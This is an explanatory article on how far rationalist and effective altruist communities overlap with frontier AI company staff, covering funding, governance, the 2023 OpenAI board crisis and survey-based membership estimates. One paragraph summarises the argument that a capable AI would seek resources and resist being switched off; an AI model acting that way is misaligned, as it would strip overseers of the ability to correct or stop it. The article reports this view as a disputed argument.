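# Frontier AI company staff and the rationalist and effective altruist communities: how far they overlap, and whether the staff form a subculture

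## What are the rationalist and effective altruist communities, and how did AI companies become tied to them?

The rationalist community and the effective altruist movement are two small, overlapping groups that formed in the late 2000s, the first around a few blogs and the second around charities that tried to measure how much good a donation does. Both came to see advanced artificial intelligence as a danger to humanity's survival years before most computer scientists gave the idea much thought. Their members and donors then helped to found, finance or govern several of the frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general AI models. Anthropic has the closest ties. OpenAI once had strong ties but lost most of the formal ones in 2023. Google DeepMind got part of its first funding from the same circle, while Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) have few ties.

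### The rationalists

In November 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, and the economist Robin Hanson started a group blog called Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky posted there frequently, and in February 2009 he moved his essays to a new site, LessWrong, where readers could also publish. The essays, known as the Sequences, cover the ways human reasoning goes wrong and draw heavily on probability theory and the psychology of cognitive bias.

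The central tool is Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising beliefs in proportion to the evidence. A person starts with the odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by how many times more likely the new evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose someone puts the odds that a colleague will resign at 1 to 4, then notices behavior that is three times as likely in a person about to resign as in one who is staying. The odds should move to 3 to 4, raising the probability from 20% to about 43%. Rationalists took from this the habit of putting numbers on their beliefs and talking about "updating" them. They also distinguish epistemic rationality, which is holding true beliefs, from instrumental rationality, which is acting to get what one wants.

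Yudkowsky's long fan novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, serialised between 2010 and 2015, drew many of the community's early members. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter said they had found the site through it. That same year Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote for LessWrong, started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, and much of the readership followed him. He has blogged under the name Astral Codex Ten since January 2021. In 2018 LessWrong got new software and a companion site, the AI Alignment Forum, for technical work on AI. Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley non-profit, runs both sites and owns a conference campus, Lighthaven.

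The rationalist community consists of the people who gather around LessWrong, Astral Codex Ten and their meetups, who try to reason better and who often worry about AI. It has no membership list, and people near its edge tend to call themselves "rationalist-adjacent", so any count of its members depends partly on whom the counter chooses to include.

### The effective altruists

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find where money or work does the most good. It came out of philanthropy and moral philosophy. Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky founded GiveWell in 2007 because, according to Open Philanthropy, they wanted to give to charity but had little time for research and could not find well-evidenced recommendations. In 2009, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can in Oxford. Its members pledge at least a tenth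 of their income to effective charities. The movement's name dates from 2011.

Large-scale funding began at the same time. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set up Good Ventures in 2011 to give away their fortune within their lifetimes. GiveWell and Good Ventures incubated Open Philanthropy, which became the movement's biggest funder and took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Much of its giving has gone to malaria nets, farm animal welfare and other causes unrelated to AI.

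### Why both turned to AI

Yudkowsky was worried about AI before he began writing about bias. He co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000, and he wrote the Sequences partly to train people to think clearly about the problem. He argues, roughly, that engineers may one day build systems that outperform people at nearly every mental task, and that this ability would not guarantee good aims, because a system can pursue almost any goal competently. Almost any goal would also give such a system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. A modest error in the goal could therefore cause humanity to lose control of its future, with no chance to try again. Sceptics have disputed every step, most often the assumption that a capable machine would single-mindedly pursue a fixed goal.

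Effective altruists reached the same conclusion by comparing causes. They estimate how much good solving a problem would do, how far extra effort would go towards solving it, and how few people already work on it, then multiply the answers to get a rough value for the next dollar or career. Many also believe that people in the distant future matter as much as people alive now, a view known as longtermism. On that view, existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, outweighs nearly everything else even when its probability is small. In the early 2010s hardly anyone worked full time on the dangers of advanced AI, so the cause rated as highly neglected. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wider public, including several people with the means to act on it.

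The AI safety field grew out of this. It consists of researchers and policy staff, inside and outside the companies, who try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Many now enter it through a fellowship, a months-long training programme for jobs in the field. The best known is MATS, in Berkeley. Many people in AI safety belong to neither community, and the field has grown much faster than either community has.

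### How far the two groups coincide

In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 664 of 3,060 respondents (21.7%) described themselves as effective altruists. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% of respondents had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, and by 2020 that figure had dropped to 8.2%. Respondents were self-selected, and those who first heard of EA through LessWrong were not necessarily LessWrong members. Still, the surveys suggest that LessWrong was very important to early EA and became less so as EA found other ways to recruit.

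Overlap is the share of one group who also belong to another, so it depends on which group is the denominator. Suppose a movement has 10,000 members and 200 of them work at a company of 2,000 people. The overlap is 2% of the movement and 10% of the company. Both figures are correct, so writers can choose the one that makes the connection look stronger or weaker.

Rationalists share a way of thinking and a taste for argument, including about subjects considered impolite, and have fairly few formal institutions, whereas effective altruists are united by a purpose and have pledges, grant-makers, conferences and career advisers. Some rationalists don't consider themselves effective altruists, and an effective altruist who works on deworming in Kenya may never have read Yudkowsky. The critics Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres nonetheless group both with transhumanism, longtermism and several other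 ideologies in a bundle they call TESCREAL.

Many members of both groups settled in the San Francisco Bay Area near the AI companies, often in shared houses. Some of this clustering would result from homophily, sociologists' term for people's tendency to form ties with others like themselves, even if no one planned it. Insularity goes beyond homophily and is the degree to which a group's ties, information and hiring stay within the group. A subculture is a group inside a larger society with its own identity, norms and language and with dense internal ties. Bay Area rationalists fit that description fairly well. AI company employees may or may not fit it, since a person can work with rationalists for years without reading LessWrong.

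### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

DeepMind's connection began at the Singularity Summit, an annual conference held by Yudkowsky's institute. The investor Peter Thiel was one of the institute's main backers. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 summit in San Francisco and used the trip to pitch him. Thiel's venture fund became the first large investor in DeepMind, which the two men founded that year with Mustafa Suleyman. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become interested in AI risk through Yudkowsky's writing, also invested, as did Musk.

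Legg's interest went beyond finding investors. He had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in a 2011 interview on LessWrong he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, ahead of engineered pathogens. Neither of his co-founders was as visibly active on the site. Google bought the company in 2014, including the early investors' stakes. After that, the company was tied to the two communities only through individual researchers, and nobody from either community held a formal position of control.

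### OpenAI and the $30 million grant

Altman, Musk and a group of researchers launched OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, partly because they feared what an advanced AI might do in the wrong hands. They and the rationalists had similar views on the size of the problem but differed on the remedy. OpenAI's launch statement promised to distribute AI as broadly as possible. Scott Alexander responded with an essay, "Should AI Be Open?", in which he worried that publishing everything would give a dangerous technology to careless people along with everyone else.

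Musk supplied much of OpenAI's early cash, giving about $38 million before he left in February 2018, as Legum reported in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (2026). The EA contribution was similar in size. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years, and it explained its reasons in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). The grant bought no equity. Its main purpose was a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, oversee its safety and governance work with one other director, and visit the office about once a week. Open Philanthropy had concluded that a few companies at the leading edge would matter far more than research groups working only on risk, and it named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two that best fitted its criteria. It had earlier disagreed with OpenAI about openness, but judged that OpenAI had since moved closer to its own view.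 It also hoped to improve OpenAI's connections with the "risk-focused AI community".

At the foot of the same page, Open Philanthropy chose to disclose that two researchers at OpenAI, the grant's recipient, were also its own technical advisers. The two, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, lived in the same house as Open Philanthropy's executive director, Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Effective altruists themselves objected that such an arrangement erodes trust even if nobody behaves badly, and that a rule against the appearance of impropriety would remove the need to judge each case. That objection seems right, but so does the reply that only a few dozen people worked seriously on the subject in 2017, and many of them knew each other.

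### Anthropic's founders and first investors

Dario Amodei, by then OpenAI's head of research, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. Both siblings had been close to EA since its early days. Dario was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and had written a guest post for GiveWell's blog. Daniela is married to Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025.

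The common distinction between safety staff, who work on making models safe, and capabilities staff, who work on making them more able, is also hard to apply to the founding team. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding, it credited its team with earlier research that included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and work on interpreting neural networks, but also GPT-3 and the scaling laws, which did most to persuade the industry that bigger models would be better. Critics within the AI safety field have argued that the founders therefore helped to start the race they say they fear. Defenders answer that if worried people leave frontier research, only unworried people will remain to do it, and that a few months' delay would not justify that. The disagreement depends on how long a boycott would delay frontier research, which nobody knows.

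Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. The other investors Anthropic named were James McClave, Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a funder with roots in EA. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then one of EA's most prominent donors, led the second round, of $580 million, a year later, when Anthropic had about 40 employees. Lists of Anthropic's backers sometimes wrongly put him among the founding investors. Anthropic also named Tallinn and two of Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, as investors in the second round. According to Tallinn, FTX bought about $500 million of non-voting shares. FTX collapsed in November 2022, a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and the bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024.

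People with links to one or both communities led both of Anthropic's first two funding rounds. Tallinn thinks the founders could easily have raised the same money elsewhere, perhaps on better terms, but wanted investors who would not press for profit early on. He says that having sympathetic investors may have helped with recruiting. His policy has been to invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and he has conceded that criticism of this policy is fair. The community that supplied Anthropic's first money never agreed about the company. Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong writer, turned down the chance to invest because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or bias his own judgement.

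### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to gain influence as the company grew, whereas investors' influence fades. The Trust's five members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors, a share that Anthropic said would rise to a majority within four years. The founders wanted a majority of the board to answer partly to people with no such stake.

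Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, announced in 2023, after what the company described as a year-long search. All of them had some link to EA, though the links differed a good deal:

| Founding trustee | Post in 2023 | Link to EA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US | Ran an EA organisation, and later led the Centre for Effective Altruism |
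| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | Former technical adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | Former managing director of GiveWell |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action | Her charity received GiveWell-directed grants over many years |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation | RAND received Open Philanthropy funding |

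Robinson worked at the centre of the movement, while Bahl and Matheny were tied to it largely through the funders of some of their organisations' work. Anthropic said it had looked for people with a deep understanding of AI's risks, and in 2022 such a search would have repeatedly led to this circle even if nobody had cared about affiliation. Still, most of the people who would one day pick the company's directors came from a narrow network. Another member of that network, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on the board for a time. He worked at Open Philanthropy and had earlier run Yudkowsky's institute.

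### Meta and xAI

Meta's main connection to these communities is Moskovitz's fortune, which came from shares in Facebook, as the company was then called, and paid for much of the EA movement. He left the company in 2008. Meta's AI work has no comparable link to the communities. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for most of its history, was one of the best-known opponents of the view that AI threatens human survival.

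Musk's ties to these communities are personal. He invested in DeepMind, co-founded OpenAI, and has given money or public support to people and institutions close to the rationalists. When he launched xAI in 2023, the company named Dan Hendrycks as an adviser. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had funded. xAI's ties through Musk and Hendrycks are much weaker than Anthropic's, which include money, trustees and friendships.

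### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, were two of the board's six members. The four who voted to dismiss him were OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

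Toner and McCauley were the two with EA ties. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and was employed at a Georgetown University research centre that Open Philanthropy had largely funded. She had joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it. McCauley sat on the British board of Effective Ventures, the charity group that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Sutskever worried intensely about the dangers of advanced AI, but neither he nor D'Angelo came from the movement.

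The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, then replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch who moved in rationalist circles. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wished to follow them. On 20 November employees published a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new initial board of Bret Taylor, Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

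Many people in the technology industry concluded that effective altruists had tried to seize or wreck the company. But the two directors with EA ties could not have dismissed Altman alone. The board had six members, and they needed the votes of both Sutskever and D'Angelo. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for the company, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In testimony that Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026), Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. A director might vote to remove a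 chief executive over such statements out of concern for safety, or simply because directors need accurate information.

The letter is also weaker evidence than it might seem from the number of signatures. More than nine in ten employees signed, but a collapse of the company would have ruined their pending share sale, and they signed within a few days while colleagues watched the count go up. The letter shows that almost no employees were prepared to side publicly with the board, but not how many signatories had EA or rationalist sympathies. Sutskever's signature is a reason not to read it as a vote on AI risk.

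The crisis ended the communities' formal power at OpenAI, since no director with a background in EA organisations remained, but individual employees kept their friendships and affiliations. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led the team responsible for controlling future superhuman systems, left the company. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike went to Anthropic. The crisis also further damaged EA's reputation, already hurt by Bankman-Fried's fraud, in the industry where effective altruists had most wanted influence.

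### Is Anthropic an effective altruist company?

In 2025, *Wired* asked Anthropic's leaders about effective altruism. Daniela Amodei said she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and did not identify with the term, which struck her as "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that EA was "not a theme of the organization or anything".

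A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, responded with a list of connections that included most of the facts above: Dario Amodei's pledge and his years in a house with Karnofsky, the early investors, and the three trustees then serving, Robinson, Shah and Bahl. The list added that Askell was the 67th person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, that many early and senior employees called themselves effective altruists or had worked for EA organisations, and that Anthropic had hired someone to work on the welfare of AI models, a question few people outside EA discussed. It also included the founders' promise to give away most of their money, which *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) puts at 80% of their wealth. The writer wanted Anthropic to be more candid about these ties, though not necessarily to call itself an EA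 organisation, and argued that a newcomer who read the two quotations would think it was a large firm that happened to employ a few effective altruists. The writer inferred that the company had deliberately distanced itself from a damaged brand, and said this made it harder to trust on larger matters.

Anthropic's defenders argued that knowing people in a movement, or having once belonged to it, is different from sharing its views now. They noted that the pledges were more than ten years old and that some other early signatories had since lost patience with EA. They also argued that people outside EA give to charity too, that a charity does not become Catholic by taking money from Catholic donors, and that marrying an expert does not make someone an expert. Bahl had worked in global health before EA had a name. Others pointed out that the case rested on a few dozen words in a long article,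 which had itself described the investors' EA links, and that two guarded answers to a journalist are weak evidence of a company policy.

Some of this is persuasive, since pledges and grants are weak evidence of what a person believes a decade later, and the list doesn't count current staff. But the critics mostly objected to Amodei playing down her history, not to her declining the label. Her phrase "not the expert" is hard to defend, because her husband co-founded GiveWell and ran Open Philanthropy, and she had herself described her brother as a very early GiveWell fan. Askell's remark is easier to defend because it was about the organisation, not her own past. The fairest comparison may be from an Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist and said the company is far more "EA-flavored" than almost any other large firm, but far less so than an actual EA organisation. The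 same employee noted that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes from people associated with EA.

The list is partly out of date. Matheny and Christiano had left the Trust before it appeared, and in January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Robinson and Bahl had finished their terms and that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the trustees in October 2026 as Shah, Stubbs, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. One seat was empty because Cuéllar had left in August to become an Anthropic executive. Shah is the only remaining founding trustee and the only one of the four who has had a career in EA. Anthropic has not said that it wanted fewer effective altruists, and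 because it is preparing to sell shares to the public, it has other reasons to want a central banker.

The directors the Trust has picked are even further removed from these communities. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong writer loops (2026) counted seven board seats in October, four of them filled by the Trust. Reed Hastings of Netflix, the former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, held three of those four. The fourth was vacant, so the board had three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

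## How many frontier AI employees belong to these communities?

Members of the two communities almost certainly make up a much larger share of the companies' safety staff than of their total staff. A more exact estimate is hard to defend because the companies do not publish their employees' affiliations. The existing figures come from the communities' surveys of their own members, one commenter's private spreadsheets and remarks by individual employees.

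### Two shares that are easy to confuse

The main error to avoid is reading the share of community members who work at AI companies as if it were the share of AI company staff who are community members. One can get from the first to the second only by knowing the size of both groups:

share of staff who are members = share of members who are on the staff × (number of members ÷ number of staff)

A community survey can supply the first term on the right. The number of members is a guess, and the number of staff has been changing from month to month.

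The share also depends on which staff one counts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the companies employ 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 (10%) are members, and that 300 of the employees form a safety group, of whom 150 (50%) are members. Someone who knows the companies mainly through their safety researchers will think that half of all employees are members, and someone who deals with the sales team may never knowingly meet one. Most of the members, 850 of the 1,000, still work outside the safety group, where they make up just under 9% of the 9,700 employees.

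In *2022 Survey Results*, the organiser of LessWrong's reader census warned against confusing two such shares. The census asked for the probability that shape-shifting reptiles secretly rule the world, and all three people in one category of non-Protestant Christians put it at 1% or more. The organiser told readers not to conclude anything about Christians from this, and noted that P(B|A), the probability of B among people who are A, is a different quantity from P(A|B).

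### What the LessWrong census shows

The census is a voluntary questionnaire that LessWrong users have run in most years since 2009. In 2022 it drew 186 responses, and 32 of the people who named a field (18.0%) were in AI. In 2023 it drew 558 responses, and 82 of the roughly 525 people who named a field (15.6%) were in AI. The fall is too small to show a real change. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, chance alone could have moved the 2022 figure by nearly six percentage points in either direction and the 2023 figure by about three.

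Both figures also predate the hiring of most of the companies' present staff. "In AI" is a loose category, because the 2023 question covered the field in which people worked or studied. A doctoral student and an engineer at Anthropic would have given the same answer. Of the respondents, 26.1% were students and only 35.8% worked for a profit-making firm. Even if all 82 had worked at frontier companies, they would have been less than 1% of the roughly 11,000 people whom four of those companies employed in early 2026. The true share could be higher, because most LessWrong readers never fill in the census, but a sample this small provides little information about the companies.

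Who responds to the census depends heavily on who hears about it. Responses fell by 98% between 2016 and 2020, from 3,083 to 61, which is unlikely to reflect an equal fall in readership. In 2023 the organiser advertised the census in different places on different days, and responses jumped after each advertisement. About three-quarters of respondents found the link on LessWrong and a sixth found it on Discord, a chat service. The 2022 census seems to have attracted unusually devoted people: 19 respondents attended meetups regularly and 11 ran them regularly, a ratio the organiser attributed to who had taken the census. More devoted members might be more likely to work in AI, but frontier company staff may have less time than students for a long questionnaire, so it is unclear whether the 15.6% is too high or too low.

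The census is more useful for measuring how far the two communities overlap. In 2023, 28.2% of those who answered said they considered themselves members of the effective altruism community, 34.7% chose "sorta" and 37.1% said no. The published figure for 2022 was 71.2%, but the two years are not comparable. The 2022 figure represents 74 people out of only about 104 who gave an answer about neighbouring communities, and they made up 40% of all 186 respondents. The 2023 census also let people with a partial attachment answer "sorta". On the 2023 figures, the share of rationalists who are also effective altruists is 28% if only "yes" answers count and 63% if "sorta" is included.

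A newer census ran in the winter of 2025–26. According to its announcement, *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), it would close around 8 January 2026, with an analysis planned for late that month. The organiser also invited people who consider themselves only "rationalist adjacent", partly as a comparison group. That is sensible for studying the edge of the community, but it means that not all respondents can be counted as rationalists. The results would update the estimated share of LessWrong readers who work in AI, but would not show what share of the companies' staff read LessWrong.

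### Larger surveys have the same limit

Scott Alexander's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) covers 5,975 readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, more than ten times as many people as the 2023 LessWrong census. His write-up does not discuss where they work. About 5,500 respondents let him publish their answers, which anyone can download and sort, though he removed or blurred some details to protect anonymity. For example, he dropped countries with fewer than ten respondents and recorded every income above $1 million as $1 million.

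A survey like this could establish the minimum number of Alexander's readers at a company if it asked people to name their employer. If 200 respondents truthfully said they worked at Anthropic, then Anthropic would employ at least 200 of his readers. The survey could not establish a maximum, because nobody knows how many other readers at the company didn't take it. Reading the blog is also a weaker tie than belonging to a community. Even among the LessWrong users who answered the 2023 census, only 34.1% called themselves members of the community around Alexander's blog, and another 33.9% said "sorta".

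The EA Survey, the movement's own recurring questionnaire, also samples effective altruists rather than AI company staff. It can show what jobs its respondents hold, but finding out what share of OpenAI's engineers are effective altruists would require surveying those engineers.

### The estimate that 55% of EA's safety talent works at Anthropic

In a LessWrong comment thread about whether it is fair to treat "the EAs" and Anthropic's leadership as one group, one commenter said it was, and claimed that more than half of the "talent-weighted" safety people in EA worked at Anthropic. Another participant doubted this, especially if the count included people in non-technical work, and asked what it was based on. The first commenter replied that the figure came from spreadsheets made over several years, that a number of other people had looked at it, and that the current best guess was around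 55%. Listing the organisations that employ people full time on safety had produced a figure well above 50%, but the commenter thought that was an overcount.

The commenter was estimating where effective altruists in AI safety work, so the 55% figure is not the share of Anthropic's staff, or of its safety staff, who belong to the movement.

Weighting by talent also affects the result, because it gives more weight to researchers the counter rates highly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100 effective altruists in AI safety and 30 of them work at Anthropic. If each of those 30 counts as three people and everyone else counts as one, Anthropic's share is 90 out of 160, or 56%, compared with 30% by headcount. The commenter gave no weights in the thread, so nobody can convert the estimate back to a headcount, and the weights depend on one person's view of who is good.

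Published staff counts suggest that the estimate depends heavily on its weights or definitions. By one count from March 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 full-time safety staff between them. Even if all 170 worked at Anthropic and were effective altruists, a 55% share by headcount would imply only about 310 effective altruists working on safety worldwide. That seems low for a field of well over a thousand people that grew largely out of these communities. The commenter may have counted many more of Anthropic's employees as safety people than the journalist did, or the share by headcount may be well below 55%. The estimate is still useful because it comes from somebody who has tried to list the people concerned. It makes it hard to believe that effective altruists are a small minority of Anthropic's safety researchers, but it doesn't support a more exact conclusion.

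### How many people work at the companies?

Staff numbers have grown so fast that a year-old estimate of the share who belong to these communities is probably wrong today. Anthropic had roughly 2,000 employees in early February 2026, according to the Bloomberg columnist Olson (*Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*, 2026). By 30 September it had about 5,300, according to its registration filing, as cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI had about 4,500 in March and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, mostly by hiring for product development, engineering, research and sales (Intelligibberish, *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight*, 2026).

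Growth on this scale can reduce a community's share of the staff even if no members leave. If, hypothetically, 500 of Anthropic's 2,000 employees in February had been members, and none of the people who joined afterwards were, the share would have fallen from 25% to 9% in under eight months. The same arithmetic gives a rough check on claims that most of the company's staff are effective altruists. Even on the unrealistic assumption that every employee in early February was one, at least 650 of the people who joined later would also have had to be effective altruists to bring the share to half in September.

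Counts of safety staff vary far more than counts of total staff. In March, Olson (2026) concluded in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people who focus on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, based on what she called a rough estimate. Mentat's summary of her column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the total as about 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Mentat also objects that the count lacks a definition of safety work.

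A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum had made a very different count in September 2025 while trying to measure the whole AI safety field. The table compares the two counts. Each combined figure for two companies is Olson's total minus the figures for the other companies.

| Company | All staff, early 2026 | Safety and governance staff, forum count, 2025 | Safety staff, Olson's count, March 2026 |
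| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | about 4,500 | 25 | about 200 |
| Anthropic | about 2,000 | 40 | about 170, with Google DeepMind |
| Google DeepMind | about 4,500, with xAI | 40 | about 170, with Anthropic |
| xAI | about 4,500, with Google DeepMind | not listed | 2 or 3 |
| Meta | not counted | 5 | not counted |

The eightfold difference between counts of OpenAI's safety staff made six months apart probably reflects different definitions of safety work rather than growth. The forum contributor counted people who work full time on technical safety research or governance, estimating their number from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published papers. A broader count could include people who test products before release, write usage policies or stop users from getting help with crimes. These are also safety jobs, but there is less reason to expect rationalists in them. A narrow definition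 of safety staff will therefore tend to give a higher membership share than a broad one, but of a smaller group.

Most of Meta's tens of thousands of employees have nothing to do with frontier models, so the share of all Meta staff who belong to these communities would not show how common membership is among its AI researchers. Google DeepMind has a similar but milder problem, because it is part of Google and the boundary between the two has moved over the years.

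### The size of the AI safety field

The forum contributor estimated that there were about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same person had estimated 400 for 2022. The contributor found organisations with the help of an AI search tool, visited their websites, and made an informed guess at the number of staff at each.

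Readers reported both undercounts and overcounts. The list gave 10 people for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group, but a researcher there said the number should be about 18. Another reader said Google DeepMind's technical safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 listed. One organisation appeared twice. A member of a Cambridge institute listed with 25 people thought that perhaps a quarter of the institute's work was relevant. Another reader noticed that the contributor's figures for past years had risen with each revision, and inferred that the current technical figure of 600 should probably be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200. The largest gap may come from people who do safety research at organisations that don't describe themselves as safety organisations. According to EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity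 that is part of the EA movement, says "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including researchers at the big companies and in universities.

The figures of 1,100 and several thousand AI safety workers do not set an upper limit on the number of community members at the companies, because working in AI safety is separate from belonging to one of these communities. Many members train models, build products, run data centres or recruit staff, and a count of safety workers leaves them out. Being on the forum list also doesn't imply membership, since it includes 50 people at the European AI Office, an arm of the European Commission, and 15 each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which grew out of concerns about fairness and corporate power. Only about 110 of the 1,100 worked at the frontier companies.

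### Who counts as a member?

Asking people whether they belong will miss some who do, since even people with close ties to EA, such as Daniela Amodei, may decline the label. An employee who gives a tenth of her salary to charities GiveWell recommends and goes to EA conferences may still answer no because the label irritates her colleagues or she dislikes the movement's leaders. Rationalists have a similar habit of calling themselves "adjacent". In the 2023 LessWrong census, which people could answer anonymously, more respondents chose "sorta" than "yes" when asked about EA. A survey run by an employer would probably get even fewer firm yeses.

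Looking for public traces of involvement avoids the problem of labels but has other problems. A search for employees who have written on LessWrong would miss people like the 42% of 2023 survey respondents who had never registered an account or never posted anything. The Giving What We Can pledge is easier to check for those who sign publicly, but some pledges are too old to show who belongs now.

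Counting people by their values, by contrast, overstates membership. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argued that nearly all the people who do most to make advanced AI go well have "EA-type values", such as caring about the scale of a problem, treating strangers' interests as equal to one's own and taking strange ideas seriously. The contributor named more than a dozen examples, including Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, and said it didn't matter much whether they called themselves effective altruists, but acknowledged some selection bias from knowing a lot of effective altruists.

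Other people on the forum argued that if "top" work means the work that effective altruists consider most important, the people who do it are almost certain to hold EA values. One of them added that the people with most influence over AI are those who build the models, and that Altman is hardly an effective altruist. EA values are also common outside the movement. A health economist who compares lives saved per dollar would pass the test without ever having heard of EA, and so would many religious people who give away a tenth of their income. Measuring values may well be the better way to predict how staff will behave, but it is a poor way to count members.

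Critics of effective altruism can define membership as broadly as its admirers can. The day after Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Shultz (2026) wrote in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the company now employed many newly rich people who were open effective altruists, were "hiding in plain sight" or were at least "EA-curious". A survey could count the first group. The second consists by definition of people who would not admit to belonging, so an employee's denial would not be evidence against membership, as it would be for the first group. The third could include anyone who has read a book by MacAskill.

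### What range does the evidence allow?

A fair but rough guess is that between a quarter and two-thirds of safety staff were members of these communities in early 2026. Of the 373 people in Olson's count, about 200 were at OpenAI, where there is almost no evidence on membership, and about 173 were at the other three companies, mostly Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Assuming that a tenth of the OpenAI group and half of the others are members, the total is about 106 people, or 28%. Assuming half of the OpenAI group and four-fifths of the others, it is about 238, or 64%. The lower end fits a definition limited to people who would say yes without hesitation, and the upper end fits one that includes the "sortas". The share could be higher among the smaller group who research how to prevent loss of control over AI.

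The range for all staff is based on weaker evidence. Community members on safety staff would make up between 1% and 2% of the 11,000 people at the four companies. The rest depends on how many members work in other jobs, and there is almost no evidence about that. The Anthropic employee who called the company "EA-flavored" also wrote that they knew many colleagues who identify as effective altruists, but "many" could mean 50 or 500. If 1% of everyone outside safety belongs to one of the communities, the overall share is about 2%, and if 8% does, it is about 10%. A higher share would require more than 850 members in jobs outside safety, which is possible, but nobody has produced evidence of it. Hiring since March has probably lowered the share, because so much of it was for products and sales.

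The available data don't support an estimated range for technical staff as a whole, meaning researchers and engineers of every kind. The available headcounts do not separate technical staff from other employees, and the community surveys group people who train frontier models with people who study machine learning at university. The share is probably lower than among safety staff and higher than among all staff, but the second comparison is uncertain because community members also take jobs in policy, recruitment and operations.

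The ranges also can't be split by company with any confidence. Anthropic's share is very likely the highest, given its founders, its early investors and the estimate that much of EA's safety talent works there. Community members are very unlikely to be a majority of its whole staff, though, given how many people it hired in 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta employ some members, but there is no published basis for estimating a percentage. Olson counted two or three safety staff at xAI, so a single resignation could change the share among them by a third or more.

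## How does hiring bring community members into the companies?

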